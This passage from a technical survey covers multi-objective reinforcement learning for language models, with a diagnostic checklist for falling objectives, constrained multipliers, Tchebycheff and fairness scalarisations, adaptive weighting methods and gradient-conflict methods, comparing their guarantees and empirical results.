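On MBPP, COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but conciseness ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864. COVER failed on XSum, where coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, while its share of the weight rose only from 33% to 35%. Lu and Jiang conclude that COVER helps only with gradual declines, protects one objective at another's expense, and cannot reverse a collapse.

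### An ordered diagnosis

Changing the weights changes the goal of training, which can hide a fault without repairing it. It therefore comes last.

| Check | Result | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train each objective alone | It falls here too | Faulty optimisation, unsuitable data or a bad reward |
| | It holds up alone but falls in the joint run | The other objectives |
| | Its reward is high but the outputs are useless | A reward that needs a condition, such as correctness |
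| 2. Plot each raw return and the weighted sum | The weighted sum rises | A trade-off that the weights may be asking for |
| | The weighted sum falls as well | Unstable training, or normalisation that changed the weights |
| | The return falls only on held-out prompts | Overfitting |
| 3. Measure the covariances | Mostly negative | Conflict within prompts, with the split showing which reward is responsible |
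| | Positive while the objective falls | Effects between prompts, large steps or other departures from the law |
| | Near zero because the reward hardly varies | An objective that has saturated or lost its signal |
| 4. Compare the gradients | Clearly negative cosine | Conflict in the shared parameters |
| | Positive cosine but very different lengths | One objective dominating the update |
| | Cosine near zero | Nothing definite |
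| 5. Repeat with other seeds | Only some runs fall | Instability |
| | All runs fall | A systematic cause |
| 6. Raise the objective's weight | It recovers and others decline | A real trade-off, which the designer has to price |
| | It does not move | A lost signal, or weights still on the same side of a breakpoint |
| | It falls further | Faulty training |

**Training alone.** This check comes first because an objective can fall even when it is trained alone. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a single reward, for correct answers within a length limit, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition kept falling under GRPO. They traced the loss to noisy advantages, collapsing entropy and too many prompts without a useful signal, none of which a change of weights would have addressed. At the start, all 16 answers to nearly half the prompts earned no reward. Normalising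 over the whole batch, raising the upper clipping limit and replacing prompts whose answers all earned the same reward restored the lost accuracy, with answers over 70% shorter.

Single-objective runs also prevent false conclusions about a remedy. Lu and Jiang tried to remove interference by penalising large logits, and accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero when it was the only objective, so the penalty itself caused the drop.

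Comparing the reward models before any training takes less compute. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measures how often two reward models rank pairs of the starting model's responses in the same order. In dialogue, the reward models systematically disagreed, so improving one objective usually worsened the other. In summarisation, they agreed on about half the pairs, as unrelated rewards would, and there was little trade-off between the objectives.

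Plots of the returns need a scale that is the same for every run. In the IFEval experiments, moving weight from conciseness and constraint following to helpfulness raised the equally weighted average of the scores from 0.77 to 0.85. If these figures are comparable, the run with equal weights fell far short of its own optimum. But they may not be, because conciseness depends on the average length of each run's own earlier answers. Measuring conciseness against a fixed token limit would have settled the question.

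If one reward depends on answer length, it also helps to plot accuracy against length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that accuracy first rises and then falls as answers get longer. A run that keeps shortening its answers can therefore pass the best length and start losing accuracy, which looks like sudden interference on a plot against training steps.

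**Measuring covariances.** A designer can calculate the covariances from the rewards and final advantages already logged for checking effective weights. The full table of covariances between rewards, calculated within each prompt and then averaged, shows which pairs of objectives conflict and gives a first estimate of the weight at which the sign would change.

Comparing the objectives' gradients takes a separate backward pass for each objective on the same batch. The cosine between two gradients measures how closely their directions match, and each gradient's length multiplied by its objective's weight shows how much it contributes to the gradient of the weighted sum.

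Objectives can still interfere when the cosine between their gradients is near zero. In Lu and Jiang's runs, accuracy fell even though the cosines were mostly non-negative and approached zero. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports that the cosine between maths and question answering stayed near zero throughout training, yet maths performance later dropped. In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026), the gradients of two abilities that interfere were largely at right angles.

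*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) offers an explanation. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so any component shared by all the completions' gradients cancels. The remaining gradients tend to be nearly orthogonal between tasks, whether or not the tasks interfere.

Two gradients with a positive cosine can still cause a problem if one is much longer, because their sum mostly follows the longer one. With lengths of 10 and 1 and a cosine of 0.2, the sum has a cosine of 0.995 with the longer gradient and only 0.29 with the shorter one. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebalanced such pairs when training Qwen3-4B-Instruct to be helpful and harmless. Over three runs, helpfulness averaged 5.59 and harmlessness 6.90, compared with 5.11 and 6.41 for GRPO on the combined reward. Since both objectives improved, a trade-off between them does not explain GRPO's lower scores after 100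 training steps.

Each weight setting needs runs with several seeds, because with only one run per setting, almost any change of weights can appear to fix the falling objective. With fixed weights on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, final accuracy averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.21 between runs. With that much variation and three runs per setting, the difference between two settings' averages has a standard error of 0.17. At 1.5B, the standard deviation was about 0.05, which gives a standard error of 0.04.

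**Changing the weights.** If the fall remains after all these checks, the designer can raise the objective's weight and retrain from the start or from a checkpoint before the fall. Continuing from the damaged policy may not work. Once summaries have shrunk to four tokens, as on XSum, their coverage hardly varies within a group, so it gives almost no signal even with a larger weight.

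## Deciding when to replace fixed weights

If raising an objective's weight never gives an acceptable trade-off, the weighted sum may be the wrong goal. Fixed weights set one exchange rate between objectives, but some goals have no constant rate. For example, a designer may require a minimum level of safety and care little about safety above it. Such goals need a different objective function. In other cases the weighted sum is the right goal but training optimises it poorly, and some methods then change the weights during training.

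### A minimum level for one objective

Suppose the designer wants the most helpful policy with a safety return of at least c. As we saw, a multiplier λ turns this into maximising J₁ + λ(J₂ − c). Constrained learning finds λ and the policy together by repeating two steps:

1. Train the policy on the weighted sum J₁ + λJ₂.
2. Measure J₂ and replace λ with λ + η(c − J₂), or with zero if that is negative. Here η is a step size.

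The multiplier rises while safety is too low and falls while there is safety to spare.

Running this once and then using the final multiplier as a fixed weight can fail, as we saw in the three-action problem with c = 0.8. The best policy there mixes the second and third actions equally, and no fixed weights make it the only optimum. The two actions tie at the multiplier of 1.5, so training with fixed weights of (1, 1.5) may settle on the third action alone, whose safety return is only 0.6. With a slightly higher safety weight, the only best policy is to always take the second action, which is safe but has no helpfulness.

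The next table shows how the multiplier changes from λ = 1 with η = 0.4, assuming that each round produces the best policy for its weights.

| Round | Multiplier | Best action | Safety return | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | third | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 1.48 | third | 0.6 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 1.56 | second | 1.0 | 1.48 |
| 9 | 1.48 | third | 0.6 | 1.56 |

From round 7 onwards the policy alternates between the two actions, and the solution is their average rather than either action alone. The designer should therefore keep the policies from many rounds and pick one at random for each episode. Deploying only the last policy gives a safety return of 0.6 or 1, depending on when training stopped.

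A short calculation gives the guarantee. Adding up the multiplier updates over K rounds shows that

average of ( c − J₂ ) ≤ ( λ_{K+1} − λ₁ ) / (ηK)

In the example, the average safety return after 100 rounds falls short of the requirement by at most 0.56/40 = 0.014. The multiplier λ stays bounded if some policy exceeds the requirement by a margin ξ. Let R be the range of J₁. Once λ is above R/ξ, no gain in J₁ can make up for missing the requirement, so the best policy meets it and λ falls. A similar calculation bounds the loss in J₁. If η is proportional to 1/√K, both errors shrink like 1/√K, so on the order of 1/ε² rounds are enough for an error of ε.

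With a neural network, a round is usually a few gradient steps, so this guarantee does not apply directly. A KL penalty removes the ties, as it does with fixed weights, and this lets the multiplier settle.

The requirement also concerns the average over episodes. If every single reply must have a safety of 0.8, only the second action qualifies.

### Balance and the worst objective

When no objective should fall too far behind, the designer can minimise the largest weighted shortfall. This is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which Qiu and colleagues write as

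T(π) = maxᵢ wᵢ ( Jᵢ^max + ι − Jᵢ(π) )

Here Jᵢ^max is the highest return any policy can achieve on objective i alone, and ι is a tiny positive number. In the three-action problem, both maximum returns are 1. The table leaves out ι and allows randomised policies.

| First weight | Best returns, weighted sum | Best returns, Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 0.6 | anywhere from (0.6, 0.6) to (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.50) |
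| 0.7 | (1, 0) | (0.74, 0.39) |
| 0.8 | (1, 0) | (0.82, 0.27) |
| 0.9 | (1, 0) | (0.90, 0.14) |

The weights now set the ratio between the shortfalls, so with weights of (0.8, 0.2), safety falls four times as far below its maximum as helpfulness does.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the outcome is easier to control through the weights under Tchebycheff scalarisation than under a weighted sum. In their example, two actions give rewards of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and an equally weighted sum gives every mix of the two the same score. Under the Tchebycheff function, the optimal mix has a first return of 0.2 + 0.6w₁, where w₁ is the weight on the first objective, so different weights select each mix. The claim also holds in Lu and colleagues' two-state example, where no weighted sum singles out the return (9.5, 5). This return falls short of the maximum returns, 12.5 and 8.5, by 3 and 3.5, so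 Tchebycheff weights of about (0.54, 0.46) select it.

The function can also select deterministic policies that lie in a dent in the Pareto front. Suppose the third action earns (0.4, 0.4) and the agent must always pick the same action. With equal weights, the third action's largest weighted shortfall is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for each of the others.

One weakness is that the maximum ignores every objective except the worst, so a solution may leave free improvement in the rest. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation fixes this by replacing the maximum with

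T_μ(π) = μ log Σᵢ exp( wᵢ ( Jᵢ^max + ι − Jᵢ(π) ) / μ )

where μ > 0 now stands for the amount of smoothing. Every shortfall affects this sum, so with positive weights all its solutions are Pareto optimal. It differs from the original function by at most μ log m for m objectives. As μ grows, it behaves more and more like a weighted sum.

**The sample bound.** The largest of several numbers is also their largest weighted average. Qiu and colleagues use this fact to turn the problem into a weighted sum with extra weights v that change during training, much like a multiplier. Each round of their algorithm does the following:

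1. Raise vᵢ for the objectives with the largest estimated weighted shortfalls, and rescale v to sum to one.
2. Find an optimistic best policy for each objective alone, to estimate its maximum return.
3. Find an optimistic best policy for the weighted sum with weights vᵢwᵢ.
4. Run each of these policies for an episode and update the estimates.

Choosing at random among the policies from step 3 gives a T within ε of the lowest possible after on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Learning with fixed weights has the same 1/ε² rate, but its other factors are much smaller. In the earlier case with 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, the leading term is 16 billion rounds, compared with 400,000 episodes for fixed weights. The algorithm's simpler exploration bonuses may explain part of this gap.

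If the agent explores before anyone chooses the weights, the bound grows by a factor of H², but the agent can then handle new weights without collecting more data. Both results rely on mixing policies, and Qiu and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies as an open problem.

The theoretical advantage of Tchebycheff scalarisation can disappear in practice with deep networks. At any moment, its gradient comes only from the worst objective, and it jumps when a different objective becomes the worst. In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) trained a robot to find objects, avoid exposure and explore its surroundings. They tested eight weight vectors with five seeds each.

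| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Tchebycheff | 0.122 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, μ = 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, μ = 1 | 0.187 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, μ = 10 | 0.200 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| PASTA, the paper's method | 0.291 |

Among the standard methods, those closest to a weighted sum did best. PASTA adjusts μ during training, but most of its gain comes from something else, discussed below. Anyone implementing PASTA should also check the gradient of the smooth function, because the paper's formula omits the leading wᵢ from the weight on objective i. The correct weight is wᵢ exp(·)/Σ exp(·).

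### Fair shares

Fairness goals give more credit for improving a return that is low. Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2022), in *Joint Optimization of Concave Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a wireless scheduler that serves one of M users at a time. Each user's total data rate is an objective, and the scheduler maximises

log J₁ + log J₂ + … + log J_M

Maximising the sum of the logarithms of users' returns is called proportional fairness. Doubling any user's return adds the same amount to this sum, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as going from 0.4 to 0.8. The logarithm is a concave utility, meaning that its gains diminish as the return rises. It has to be applied to long-run returns, because at any one moment most users receive nothing and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

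A designer must decide whether the utility applies to the average returns or to the outcome of each episode. For example, suppose the third action in the three-action problem earns (0.4, 0.4) and the utility is √J₁ + √J₂.

| Policy | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Always take (0.4, 0.4) | 1.26 | 1.26 |

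The utility of the expected returns and the expected utility of the returns rank the policies in opposite orders. When the utility function is concave, the first is always at least as large as the second, by Jensen's inequality.

The utility of expected returns suits shares that add up over time, such as bandwidth, while the expected utility suits a designer who wants every reply to be balanced. Expected utility is also easier to train with when a language model's answer is the whole episode, because the program can calculate √r₁ + √r₂ for each answer and treat the result as an ordinary single reward. In longer tasks, the state also has to record the rewards earned so far.

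**Biased gradients.** For the utility f of expected returns, the chain rule gives

∇f(J) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂Jᵢ) ∇Jᵢ

Each update therefore follows a weighted sum whose weights depend on the current returns. Under proportional fairness, the weight on objective i is 1/Jᵢ. If the current returns are 0.8 and 0.3, the weights are 1.25 and 3.33, or 0.27 and 0.73 after rescaling to sum to 1.

The true returns are unknown, so the program must estimate them, which biases the weights. Suppose an objective's true return is 0.5, but a single episode gives 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The correct weight is 1/0.5 = 2. The estimated weight is either 5 or 1.25, which averages 3.125, so noise raises the weight by 56% on average.

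Larger batches reduce the bias, which Bai and colleagues bound by order 1/√B for a batch of B episodes. They also prove that policy gradient comes within ε of the best utility after order M⁴/ε⁴ episodes. Ganesh and Aggarwal attribute the 1/ε⁴ dependence to this bias, because keeping it small takes about 1/ε² episodes per update.

Their natural policy gradient method from March 2026, which needs only about 1/ε² samples, avoids this extra sampling in two ways. If the utility's second derivatives are well behaved, overestimates and underestimates cancel to first order, so the bias falls like 1/B and ordinary batches are enough. In the example above, averaging 100 episodes leaves a bias of less than 0.01. Proportional fairness meets the condition on second derivatives as long as every return stays above some positive level.

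For less smooth utilities they use a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator:

1. Draw a level q, with probability 2⁻ᵠ for q = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Sample 2ᵠ episodes, and calculate the weights once from all of them and once from the first half.
3. Multiply the difference by 2ᵠ and add it to the weights calculated from a single episode.

The factor 2ᵠ cancels the probability of drawing level q. On average the differences therefore add up to the correction that the largest allowed batch would give. If that batch has 1,024 episodes, the average cost is only about 10. (When the draw calls for a larger batch, the program uses one episode and no correction.)

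**Linear function approximation.** In November 2026, Lin and colleagues proved bounds for concave utilities of the occupancy measure. Their algorithm uses the derivative of the utility with respect to each state-action count as a temporary reward, which it recalculates after every policy update. It assumes that the transitions are linear in known features.

If the algorithm collects fresh episodes for every update, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes. A second version reuses old episodes and reaches the 1/ε² rate mentioned earlier. These episodes come from earlier policies, so their average features do not describe the current policy. This version therefore estimates the features the current policy would encounter by regression, working backwards through the episode.

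The theorem covers imitation of an expert, exploration that maximises entropy, and penalties for visiting unsafe states too often. It does not directly cover proportional fairness between total returns. The proof requires the temporary reward for an action in a state to depend only on how often the policy takes that action there at that step, or on a limited number of such counts. The proportional-fairness weight 1/Jᵢ depends on all of these counts.

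### Rewards that saturate

Language-model designers more often change the weights because the model already earns one easy reward nearly every time. GDPO can increase that reward's influence when there is little left to improve.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, from August 2026, proposes SA-MRPO, which multiplies each GDPO weight by

( 1 − sₖ )ᵃ

where sₖ is the batch's average reward on objective k, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a sets the strength. Suppose correctness averages 0.3 and format averages 0.95. With a = 0.75, the factors are 0.77 and 0.11, so format's share of two equal weights falls from 50% to 12%. The rule assumes that the remaining range is attainable. If noise prevents a reward from ever averaging more than 0.6, the factor never falls below 0.4ᵃ, even when nothing more can be learned.

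*SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) instead weights each objective by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its reward in the batch divided by the mean. A pass-or-fail reward has a coefficient of 1 when half the answers pass and 0.33 when 90% pass. Multiplying a reward by a constant does not change the coefficient, but adding a constant does. If failing and passing scored 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the coefficient when half the answers pass would drop from 1 to 0.33.

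Combining SAW with GDPO can in effect change the designer's goal to proportional fairness. GDPO divides each reward by its spread, and SAW multiplies by it. If the spread within groups is about the same fraction of the batch's spread for every objective, the two operations nearly cancel. Each objective's weight is then roughly proportional to 1 divided by its average reward, as in proportional fairness.

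The next table compares these methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* trained to give correct answers of limited length. Accuracy is the average over four maths tests, with the standard deviation across two or three training runs. DVAO adapts the weights to reward variance, GD²PO reduces conflicts between the separate advantages, and Focal is another method based on saturation.

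| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% ± 0.8 | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 508 |
| Focal | 45.3% ± 2.7 | 574 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, a = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

Three adaptive methods were more accurate than GDPO with fixed weights, and two were less accurate. The trained models with longer answers were generally more accurate, except for GRPO, whose answers were longer than GDPO's but less accurate, so it must have optimised poorly. The three more accurate adaptive methods may have improved by allowing longer answers, which a smaller fixed length weight would also do, but the comparison doesn't include a run with one. With so few runs, the 2.5-point difference between SA-MRPO and SAW could easily be noise.

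In separate single runs on Qwen2.5 models, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. It also exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them, though never in more than 1.7% of answers. On code, it raised the share of tests passed on three of four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 2.3 points, and did worse on the fourth.

He et al. found smaller gains on tool calling. One of the methods they compared gives more weight to objectives whose gradients agree with the overall direction of the update. The table shows overall accuracy in per cent.

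| Qwen2.5 model and normalisation | Equal fixed weights | Gradient-based weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55 | 33.41 | 33.53 |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82 | 33.93 | 34.02 |
| 3B, GRPO | 36.27 | 35.60 | 36.35 |
| 3B, GDPO | 35.58 | 36.43 | 36.62 |

SAW gained between 0.1 and 1.0 points. It added less than 3% to the time per step, while the gradient-based method added 159% to 189% with only two objectives. On summaries scored out of 20, SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO.

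### Conflicting gradients

Gradient-level methods calculate each objective's gradient separately and look for a direction that suits all of them. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses non-negative weights λ, summing to one, that make the combined gradient

d = Σᵢ λᵢ ∇Jᵢ

as short as possible. The shortest combination has a useful property: its inner product with every ∇Jᵢ is at least ‖d‖². A small enough step along d therefore raises every objective, unless d is zero and the policy is already Pareto stationary.

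MGDA doesn't let the designer choose which trade-off it reaches. Suppose a policy in the original three-action problem never takes the second action and takes the other two equally often, which earns (0.8, 0.3). The gradients for the three actions are (0.1, 0, −0.1) for helpfulness and (−0.15, 0, 0.15) for safety. With λ = (0.6, 0.4) they cancel, so MGDA stops. Gradient ascent on an equally weighted sum would continue to (0.6, 0.6). MGDA suits a designer who wants to improve a policy without making any objective worse, but not one who has chosen an exchange rate between the objectives.

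PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, makes a smaller change. If two gradients have a negative inner product, it removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other, then adds the results. In the example above, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so PCGrad removes both and also stops.

PCGrad appears to account for most of PASTA's success on the search robot. When Murillo-González and colleagues removed it, hypervolume fell from 0.291 to 0.187, below that of the plain weighted sum. When they kept PCGrad and fixed μ at 5, hypervolume was 0.290, so adapting μ made almost no difference to the average. They do not report a weighted sum with PCGrad, which would show whether the Tchebycheff function helps.

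The evidence is weaker for language models. In Lu and Jiang's comparison of nine methods, MGDA and the other gradient-level methods were not generally more reliable than a plain weighted sum.

### The case for well-tuned fixed weights

Researchers have already debated whether to replace fixed weights in supervised multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks from labelled examples. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that adding the task losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complex methods. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that specialised multi-task optimisers did no better than well-tuned fixed weights. However, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues,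 2023) proves that fixed weights can miss balanced trade-offs when the tasks share a network that is too small.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect fixed weights to do well. If the weights change during training but eventually settle, and the policy converges, the final policy is a stationary point of the weighted sum with the final weights. Changing the weights can then help only by finding good weights or by leading training along a better path. To tell these apart, a designer can retrain with the weights frozen at their final values, and again at their average values. If a frozen run does equally well, the method was useful only for finding the weights. This test can fail at a breakpoint, for the reason we saw with the multiplier.

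Recent reinforcement-learning results only partly agree with the supervised studies. Adaptive weights beat equal fixed weights in several experiments, and SA-MRPO's seven-point gain over GDPO is too large to be noise. But equal weights are a weak baseline, because tuning made fixed weights competitive in Xin and colleagues' study. Comparing COVER with its own average weights is a fairer test, and there COVER did better on one objective and worse on another.

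A fair comparison should also give both methods the same computing time. The gradient-based runs by He and colleagues took long enough for a designer to train with at least two sets of fixed weights and keep the better one.

### Matching the method to the need

| Need | Method | Guarantee | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant exchange rate | Fixed weighted sum | Everything known about a single reward | Tune the weights and check for breakpoints |
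| A minimum average level of one objective | Multiplier updated during training | Average policy within ε after order 1/ε² rounds, if each round finds the best policy | The last policy may miss the minimum |
| A chosen balance of shortfalls, or protection of the worst objective | Smooth Tchebycheff | Within ε after order 1/ε² rounds in small problems | Needs each objective's maximum return, and trains poorly with little smoothing |
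| Fair shares over the long run | Concave utility of expected returns | Within ε after about 1/ε² samples with natural policy gradient | Returns must stay above zero, and small batches bias the weights |
| A balanced result in every episode | Expected utility of each episode's returns | Single-reward guarantees, if the state records past rewards | The state grows in longer tasks |
| More effort on unsaturated rewards | SA-MRPO or SAW | None for the final trade-off | Compare with a tuned fixed weight first |
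| Improvement without making any objective worse | MGDA | A Pareto stationary policy | The starting point decides the trade-off, and each objective needs its own backward pass |
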